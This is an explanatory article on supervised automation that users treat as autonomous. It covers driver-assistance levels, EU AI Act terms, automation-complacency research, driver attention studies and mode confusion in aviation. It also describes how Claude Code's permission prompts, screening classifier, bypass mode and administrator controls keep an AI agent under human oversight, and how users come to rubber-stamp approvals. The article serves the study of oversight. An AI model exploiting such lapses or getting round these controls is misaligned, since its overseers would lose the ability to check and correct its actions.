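# Enforcing the limits of supervised automation when users treat it as autonomous

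## Supervised systems, autonomy and intended use

A supervised system is an automated system that its maker designed to be safe only while a person watches it and is ready to step in. Examples include many driver-assistance systems and many AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them do things like run code, send email or buy things. The maker can test the system before selling it, but the people who will later supervise it are untested, and they may stop supervising once the system seems to work without them.

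A driver using Ford's BlueCruise system in a Mustang Mach-E can travel on a highway with her hands in her lap. The system keeps the car in its lane, holds the speed she chose and slows down for traffic ahead, while a camera on the steering column tracks her gaze. She must still watch the road and take over when the automation fails. For example, she has to notice a car that has broken down in her lane, because the system may not brake for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the technical reasons in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford wanted to avoid false alarms from signs and bridges and the sudden braking they cause. Ford also did not expect that generation of emergency braking to activate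 for a stationary car at high speed in the dark.

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. In its Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*. It then shows a permission prompt, where the user reads the proposed action and approves or refuses that one action. The model is able to continue without approval, but Anthropic built this mode to wait for it.

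### The driving levels

The usual terms for automation in cars come from SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels: no driving automation (Level 0), driver assistance (Level 1), partial driving automation (Level 2), conditional driving automation (Level 3), high driving automation (Level 4) and full driving automation (Level 5). BlueCruise is a Level 2 system because it handles steering and speed together and leaves the rest to the driver. Its hands-free mode and the mode that requires hands on the wheel are both Level 2.

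At Level 2 the driver supervises the whole time. In the standard's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver intervenes as necessary and takes over the entire driving task immediately whenever the situation requires it, even without warning. At Level 3 the system takes over monitoring and performs the entire driving task while engaged, but the driver becomes a "fallback-ready user" who must respond to the system's requests for help. At Level 4 safety no longer depends on the driver's response. In the older SAE wording printed in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, the system copes "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately". Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes features that will require you to drive, if prompted, to stay safe from those that will require you to drive only to reach your destination.

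SAE International assigns the levels by the role that the design expects of each party, whatever that party actually does. In the standard's own example, a driver who neglects the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver. By the same logic, a Level 2 car remains at Level 2 when the person behind the wheel falls asleep, and it does not become a Level 4 car because nobody is supervising it.

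Carmakers are working on systems that let the driver look away. General Motors plans to introduce one on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to start deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, remains at Level 2 despite its name. Even so, TechSpot reported in August 2026 that some owners use it for 95% of their trips (*Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*).

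### Intended use, foreseeable misuse and operational design domain

Intended use is the purpose, users and conditions for which a maker says it designed a system. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as the use the provider intends for the system, including the setting and circumstances of that use. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Evidence of what the provider intended includes the instructions for use, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". Under this wording, the manual alone does not determine the intended purpose if the provider advertises a different use.

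Tesla's marketing shows how much advertisements can differ from instructions. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a company video in which a 93-year-old woman from San Diego uses FSD (Supervised) to visit her family and run errands. In another post, about an 87-year-old, Tesla wrote that the system "can give you back your freedom". Tesla's support page, however, requires the driver to monitor the road. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer interviewed for the article, objected that slow reactions, poor sight or memory problems may draw older people to the system and also make them a poor backup for it. White earns his living from car crash cases, but his point follows from the definition of Level 2, which requires a supervisor who can spot a hazard and react in time.

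The product's name has caused similar trouble. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over the full driving task, and that Tesla now sells it in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Little else on the German sales page changed, and it still ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous". American buyers still see the old name. If one applied the AI Act's test to this car, the manual would indicate a less ambitious intended purpose than parts of the sales material would.

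The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition applies whether or not the maker forbade the use. A driver who reads her phone on an empty highway breaks the rules in the manual, but any carmaker could have guessed that some drivers would do it. The Act attaches duties to these definitions, although those for the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

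Both terms suit a product with a definite job better than a general-purpose AI model, which can draft a letter, screen job applicants or operate a computer. In *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Bertuzzi (2025) observed that "intended purpose" is typical of product-safety law and fits poorly with such systems. He also noted that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. The intended purpose of a general-purpose model may therefore be any use its provider has not excluded.

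The operational design domain is narrower than intended use. It covers only the conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather or tasks, in which a system is designed to work. Newly Possible gives the examples of a feature for traffic jams on freeways and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A user can stay within this domain and still depart from the intended use. The driver with the phone, for example, may be on the kind of road for which Ford built BlueCruise, at a permitted speed, on a clear day.

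### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not it is permitted to. Autonomy is how much it does without a person's approval or attention. People often confuse the two because more capable systems tend to get more autonomy, but a maker can set them separately.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes what an AI system is capable of from how much autonomy people choose to give it. The paper proposes a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level ability. Alongside a scale of performance, it sets out six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent that acts fully on its own. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but does not determine which one people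 choose. The paper compares this with driving, where people will still have reasons to drive by hand even when fully self-driving cars are common, such as teaching a learner, holding a licence exam or coping with failed sensors. Its description of autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" is now out of date.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treated autonomy as a deliberate design decision. They defined it as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they named five levels after the user's role in each. To show that autonomy can vary while capability stays fixed, they imagined one agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level, and each time asked it to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

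| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes code. |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views on the plan and the sources. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take control. |
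| 4. Approver | The agent works alone and returns only for passwords, obstacles it cannot resolve and actions that need sign-off. |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and has an emergency off-switch. |

The separation has limits. Morris and colleagues thought the higher levels of autonomy may work well only if the system has certain other skills, such as knowing when to ask a person for help. But a weak system can run with high autonomy if its task is narrow enough. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which processes figures in the background all day, unsupervised.

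Both scales remain in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents them side by side, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels to sort a company's own agents by risk. ARC traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

Claude Code is a commercial example of this idea. The same model can research and propose a change without editing anything (plan mode), ask before most actions (manual mode), edit files in the working folder freely (accept-edits mode), act while a second AI model screens its actions for danger (auto mode), or skip nearly all checks (bypass mode). In a terminal, the user can switch between most of these modes with a keyboard shortcut, without changing the model's ability.

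### Offered at one level, used at a higher one

Supervised systems characteristically go wrong when people use them at a higher level of autonomy than the maker offers. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise engaged was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it struck a Honda that had stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The car ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the way moments before. The NTSB found no sign that either the Ford's driver or its automation braked or steered. It concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and had relied too heavily on the automation. Ford had supplied a Level 2 system, but in those last seconds the driver relied on the car to watch the road, which only a Level 3 system would allow.

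Neither set of levels reflects such a change, because SAE's depend on the driver's intended role and Feng's on the user's intended involvement. Feng and colleagues do come close to the problem when they list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for agents that need approval. They point out that an agent that needs only a single easy approval to carry out a risky task is about as dangerous as one that needs none.

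A programmer can raise the level by approving prompts without reading them, while Claude Code stays in Manual mode. He can also change the setting, which is open and often legitimate. Anthropic reserves bypass mode for isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the user's own machine, so whether that setting is within the intended use depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, but neither figure measures how many of those users were careless.

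The maker can also change the boundary between supervised and autonomous use. Claude Code used to ask for approval of every file edit and shell command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged that this meant a user could not start a large task and walk away. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default, so software took over most of the routine checking from the user.

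### Four ways to hold a boundary

A maker that wants its system used only at the level of automation it offers can tell the user what that level is, check the user's attention, restrict where the system works or what it does, or withdraw the system.

Makers can tell users about a system's limits through manuals, product names, training and warnings. When a user first starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Once they accept, later sessions normally skip the dialog. This method depends on the maker including the important information and on the user reading it, remembering it and acting on it. The Mach-E's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but an owner could read all of it without learning that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles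 when the car is travelling above 65 mph, because the manual does not specifically mention this.

A system checks that the user is supervising by measuring some sign of it. BlueCruise alerts drivers who look away from the road for more than five seconds at a time. In the hands-required mode it also senses force on the steering wheel, and shows a warning after 15 seconds without any. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the permission prompt, which records the user's decision but not whether they understood the command. Some prompts in Claude Code also test whether anyone is there. If the agent tries to delete something like the user's home folder while in auto or bypass mode, the terminal shows a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the deletion if nobody responds.

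Restricting what a system can do works even when the user has stopped paying attention. Ford allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, and the system switches to the hands-required mode if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. A Claude Code user or administrator can write rules that block particular actions in every mode, including bypass, and can run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files they can change. These measures limit the damage an unsupervised system can do, but they don't get the user to resume supervising it.

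Withdrawing means taking away the system, or the mode that people misuse. An organisation's administrators can turn off auto mode for all their developers, which also ends it in running sessions once the new setting reaches them. Anthropic can also turn the mode off from its own servers. The AI Act has separate terms for larger steps. A "recall" includes disabling a system that customers already have, while a "withdrawal" keeps a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A company can switch off a hosted service in minutes, but it can't switch off a copy that runs entirely on someone else's computer.

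## Why people stop supervising reliable systems

People tend to check an automated system less the longer it works without trouble. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this automation complacency. Much of the research traces the problem to the job, which requires the supervisor to keep watching for a failure that hardly ever comes, although the word "complacency" suggests a fault of character.

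### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where operators oversee a process from a control room. She observed that designers often automate a plant because they consider the operators unreliable, yet leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

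Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators do not monitor equipment well once it has run acceptably for a long time. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

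Taking over from automation is hard because manual skills fade without practice, and because an operator needs time to build an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from her phone has a few seconds to understand the traffic around her. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

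Her paper bases its argument on earlier studies and industrial experience, but one of its cases counts against it. At one automated plant, the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people use and apply automation. "Use" is a person's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation that could have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

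Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" more narrowly than the AI Act does. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe this kind of misuse as inadvertent, whereas the Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also includes knowingly breaking the maker's rules. "Over-reliance" is the less confusing term for the narrower meaning.

### The complacency experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching failures. In two experiments, forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges, and they had to catch any gauge fault the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low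 and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at detecting the software's failures than those in the other group.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report from the same laboratory, gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 adults. The researchers programmed 16 gauge faults into every ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56.25%) at low reliability, leaving the rest to the participant. In the variable condition, participants' detection rate passed 80% after the fourth of the twelve blocks, while in the constant condition it stayed low. The difference was statistically significant in every block except the first. When the researchers switched off the software's fault detection for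 the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still detected a smaller share of faults than the variable group.

Participants with constant low reliability did no better than those with constant high reliability. Their software missed seven faults every ten minutes, which should have been ample warning, yet they still overlooked many of them. The researchers had expected consistency to matter, drawing on the idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed opinion that a person forms when first using a device and that repetition strengthens. Software whose performance kept changing gave people less chance to settle on such an opinion.

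People's other tasks also affected how well they monitored. In Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 work, people who had only the gauges to monitor detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency in this setting therefore seems to be a way of dividing attention between competing tasks. The researchers encouraged this in the 1992 experiment by telling participants to focus on steering and fuel because the software would watch the gauges, although they also warned them that the software was not completely reliable. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is a separate problem, and 30-minute sessions could hardly reveal it.

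Software that misses at least two faults every ten minutes is also far less reliable than anything a carmaker could sell. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance at 99% reliability or more, but did not test this. The experiment doesn't offer an obvious remedy either, because a carmaker could hardly vary a car's reliability on purpose, and Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially increased its failures.

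### When a better system causes more harm

A more reliable system fails less often, but its supervisor may catch fewer of the failures that remain. Both effects enter the number that matters for safety:

Unhandled failures per hour = failure rate × chance that the person misses the failure

As a hypothetical example, suppose a driver-assistance system fails once every 100 hours and its driver misses 10% of the failures. That leaves 10 unhandled failures in 10,000 hours. The maker then improves the system so that it fails only once every 1,000 hours, but the driver relaxes and misses 60% of the failures, which leaves 6 unhandled in 10,000 hours. Failures have dropped by 90%, but harm has dropped by only 40%, assuming every unhandled failure does the same damage.

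| Illustrative system | Failures per 10,000 hours | Share the driver misses | Unhandled failures per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Ten times as reliable | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Five times as reliable | 20 | 60% | 12 |

In the last row, the better system causes more harm. This happens whenever the chance of a miss grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. Here the driver misses six times the share of failures she missed before, so any improvement of less than sixfold leaves her worse off. Nobody can miss more than all of the failures, which limits how large an improvement inattention can cancel out. The limit is higher for drivers who were more attentive to begin with. A driver who originally missed 10% of failures can cancel out at most a tenfold improvement, while one who originally missed 2% could cancel out a fiftyfold one.

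People may also use a better system for more hours. If the owner of the tenfold-improved car drives it for 20,000 hours instead of 10,000, she has 12 unhandled failures, compared with 10 in the original car. The extra hours reduce safety only if she would have driven them more safely by hand.

The rarity of failures may explain why experience doesn't correct the habit. At the same failure rates, someone who uses the original system for five hours a week will encounter a failure about every 20 weeks. With the tenfold improvement, the average gap is nearly four years. Between failures, she arrives home safely whether she watches the road or not, so each uneventful trip seems to confirm that watching was unnecessary.

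Researchers do not know how much the chance of a miss grows with reliability. In the 1992 experiment it did not grow between the two constant reliability levels, so the better software left fewer unhandled faults. The increase from 10% to 60% in the example is an assumption, and a real system could do better or worse. To measure the increase, researchers would have to count failures and misses for the same drivers over a long period. Failures on the road are too rare for that, so most studies record where drivers look and what they do with their hands.

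### What drivers do on the road

For *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people who commuted for a week in a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate highway. The researchers told them to use Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, as much as they felt comfortable. Overall, the drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. Their longest glances away from the road were longer when Autopilot was engaged. This change may not show in an average, but it matters because longer glances are more dangerous: a car at 70 mph travels about 100 feet every second.

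In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) examined 290 occasions when drivers turned Autopilot off in non-critical highway driving. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time before turning it off than afterward. Glances down or at the centre screen that were unrelated to driving were the most frequent, and 22% of them lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not make up for this by looking ahead for longer between glances.

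The same four researchers followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to test whether attention falls gradually while Autopilot is on (*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, 2021). Glances down and to the centre screen rose immediately after the owners engaged the system, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. The owners may have built up their trust on earlier trips. Some may also have switched Autopilot on because they already wanted to use the screen.

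Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a Volvo S90 to ten volunteers for four weeks each (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds continuous steering within the lane. The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when they drove by hand, which suggests that automated steering accounted for much of the difference.

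According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers using Pilot Assist were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. A later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), found that the odds were 17 times as high only when compared with manual driving during the same two weeks. They were about ten times as high as in the drivers' first two weeks with Pilot Assist. The drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time at first and 6.2% later.

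That analysis added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table gives the share of highway driving time they spent using their eyes and hands for something else, such as holding a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
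| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B behaved much as the theory of complacency predicts. At first they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, as if they were monitoring it closely, but within a month their distraction had more than tripled. These figures come from very little driving, however. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, and were distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes.

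Group C used Pilot Assist far more, for about 26 hours in all, and from the beginning its drivers were distracted for a third of that time. The researchers cannot say exactly why. Volvo had updated the software twice by then, and the new recruits drove more on highways. Their training covered the system's benefits, whereas the training for groups A and B had mostly covered its limits and the conditions it was built for. In the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that long exposure to roads where the system performs well may lead to distraction sooner. The result, which they had not expected, means that a maker cannot count on drivers to be cautious for the first few weeks.

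Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with a stronger design. Drivers choose when to turn automation on, and may choose quiet stretches where they would have picked up a phone anyway. To account for this, the researchers had 30 people new to Level 2 commute in one of five car models for six to eight weeks, and told them to leave the automation off one day a week. On the other days, the drivers used it for over 70% of their interstate driving and tended to take over when driving became demanding. They showed no significant increase in signs of fatigue or in fidgeting compared with the days without automation, and their use of the radio and text messages did not fit the usual fears about distraction either.

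Still, the cars issued warnings more often over the weeks, and many such warnings are prompts to look at the road or hold the wheel. A driver can be awake and looking at a screen, so the results on fatigue do not contradict the studies of glances. But the two bodies of evidence do conflict on distraction. The safest reading is that Level 2 automation makes long looks away more likely for many drivers, though the size and timing of the effect vary with the driver, the road and the car.

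### Mind-wandering and deliberate misuse

Some people stop supervising without deciding to. Their thoughts drift to something unrelated to the task, which psychologists call mind-wandering. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) connected this with a familiar problem in automation, in which an operator who has lost track of what the system is doing struggles to understand it or take back control when it behaves unexpectedly. A driver whose mind wanders may still face the road but take in less of what is there.

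A system's reliability may have little effect on how often its supervisors' minds wander. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, asked 16 people to supervise an autopilot as it avoided obstacles, for 45 minutes at each of two levels of reliability. Participants' minds wandered to unrelated matters about equally often at both levels. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, but if the finding holds, makers could not expect a less reliable system to keep drivers alert.

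Other drivers knowingly stop supervising. Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed Tesla users, one of whom described looking away from familiar roads for 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email. Another claimed to have travelled 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. The first driver also recalled reading a whole issue of the *Wall Street Journal* on a phone in a Honda Civic, so automation did not create the habit, though it may have made it easier. Some users defeated the steering-wheel sensors to stop the car's reminders.

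The right remedy depends on why the driver stopped supervising. A warning sound may be enough to bring back a driver who was daydreaming. It does much less for someone who has attached a weight to the steering wheel to silence it, so the manufacturer has to detect the weight or lock that driver out. A driver who answers emails falls between these two cases. This driver knows the rule but has broken it before without consequence, and is usually right to expect the same over the next mile.

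### Users of a coding agent

The best available evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic's study of its own product, Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

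Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, which suggests that this is not the same drift seen in cars. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concluded that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

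Good arguments support this reading. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. When they switch to automatic approval, their corrections should shift from refusals to interruptions. Repeated approval is also a poor standard of supervision, because people can approve without reading. And software suits occasional checking better than driving does, because a programmer can test finished code and discard it, but a driver cannot undo a collision.

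The interruption figures are limited evidence of vigilance, because many interruptions had more to do with getting the work done than with catching a dangerous action. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common, at 32%, was that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also noted that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

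The interruption rate per turn also depends on how long turns are, because longer turns give the user more time to interrupt. If a veteran's turns were twice as long as a beginner's, a rate of 9% per turn would amount to about 4.5% for the same length of work, slightly below the beginner's 5%. The comparison is also between different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start than those who gave up early.

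Some of Anthropic's other results fit a decline in supervision better. Among customers who build their own agents on its models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is plausible, but people are still checking a smaller share of the work where mistakes may be hardest to spot.

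Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Interventions would fall if the agent made fewer mistakes, but also if users had stopped checking its work. The intervention count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic would also need to know how many harmful actions the agent attempted and what share of them users caught.

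The approval figures show that users give up one method of supervision as they gain experience, and the interruptions show that many of them remain involved. Whether they catch as much as before is unknown. Anthropic argues from this evidence that rules should not require a person to approve every action, and that what matters is whether someone can intervene. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the weakness of routine approval also supports it. The argument is strongest for work that a user can inspect and undo. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents appeared irreversible, but checking afterwards is too late for those actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

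## Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input or situation. For example, when a driver takes her foot off the accelerator, the car slows down if cruise control is off but holds its speed if it is on. Mode confusion is a user's false belief about which mode a system is in, or about what that mode does.

The definition covers two errors. A driver who thinks her car is steering itself when the steering assistance has switched off is wrong about which mode is on. A driver who knows that hands-free mode is on, but expects it to brake from 75 mph for a stopped car, is wrong about what the mode does. A clear display can correct the first error within seconds, but the second can last for as long as she owns the car, because an indicator that reads "hands-free" only confirms what she already knows.

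Complacency and deliberate misuse don't require a false belief about the mode. To tell them apart from mode confusion, one could interrupt the driver and ask which mode is on and what the car would do if, say, the lane ahead were blocked. If she answers both correctly but wasn't watching the road, mode confusion doesn't explain her inattention.

| Problem | What the driver believes | What might help |
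|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which mode is on | The car is steering, although steering assistance has switched off | A more noticeable signal when the mode changes |
| Wrong about what the mode does | The car will brake for a stopped vehicle at any speed | Better instructions, or a design that behaves as people expect |
| Complacency | The car might fail, but it hardly ever does | Checks on the driver's attention |
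| Deliberate misuse | The rules require her to watch, but she can get away with reading | Locking her out of the system |

Complacency and mode confusion can overlap, because a complacent driver looks at the display less often and is more likely to miss a mode change. Some overtrust is also hard to classify. If the maker designed a system to brake for stopped cars and it occasionally fails, a driver who stops checking is complacent. If the maker designed it to ignore stopped cars, a driver who expects it to brake has misunderstood the mode.

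### How pilots lose track of the mode

Much of the early research on mode confusion was on airliners, whose autopilots and flight computers have many modes. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1995) argued that automation had changed the kind of mode errors people make. On simpler machines, the mode usually changed only when the operator changed it, and the typical error was to do something that would have been right in another mode. Newer aircraft could also change modes on their own, for example on reaching a target altitude. A pilot who didn't notice the change could then make a mode error by failing to step in.

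Sarter and Woods used the term "mode awareness" for a supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. They drew partly on their own simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots, published in 1994. The pilots could make the flight computer work in standard situations, but their understanding had gaps that could matter in unusual situations with little time to think.

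Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, involved both kinds of mode confusion. The NTSB's 2014 report on the accident describes roughly this sequence:

1. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called flight level change, which flies the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set.
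2. The crew had already set 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the automation began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. In that mode, pulling the levers back caused the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, to switch to "hold". It stayed on but stopped moving the levers. The cockpit display showed the new mode, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.
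5. The aircraft slowed from its target of 137 knots to about 103. The crew tried to abort the landing when they were less than 100 feet up, and the aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died.

The pilot did not know that the autothrottle was in hold mode, and he wrongly expected it to stop the aircraft from getting too slow. The NTSB concluded that this misunderstanding led him to switch off automatic speed control unintentionally, and it partly blamed the system's complexity, Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Mode confusion was only part of the explanation, because the crew also failed to monitor their airspeed, which was displayed in front of them whatever the mode.

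### Displays and automatic mode changes

The "hold" label on Flight 214 was accurate, but it did not help. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and found that the pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to notice automatic mode changes, and sometimes read a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

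One remedy is to signal mode changes through a sense other than sight. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good Vibrations*, found that people in a flight simulation noticed unexpected mode changes more often, and responded faster, when they felt a vibration on the wrist than when they had only a visual cue. Such a signal alerts pilots to a change, but they must still know what the new mode does.

Labels can also be too alike. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators could not establish why it was descending so steeply. One leading explanation was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had left the autopilot in a mode where their entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the rate they needed. Pilots set both values with the same knob, and the same window showed "-3.3" for one and "-33" for the other.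 Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the descent rate.

Car displays have similar problems. In 2019 the IIHS reported on 80 people who watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class with a Level 2 system on. Most understood when the car had adjusted its speed. Many without training could not tell when lane centring was temporarily inactive, and even those given a short introduction often could not explain why it was inactive.

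### Checking a design for confusing modes

Engineers can look for some kinds of mode confusion before they build anything. They write down two models, one of how the machine changes modes and one of how the user thinks it does, and run both through the same series of events. Wherever the results differ, a real user could be confused.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, used this method to check whether a display and manual give people enough information to do a task. They looked for three kinds of defect. In an "error state", the user's model puts the machine in one mode when it is in another. In a "blocking state", the user can trigger a mode change that their model leaves out. In an "augmenting state", the user's model includes a change that the machine will not make.

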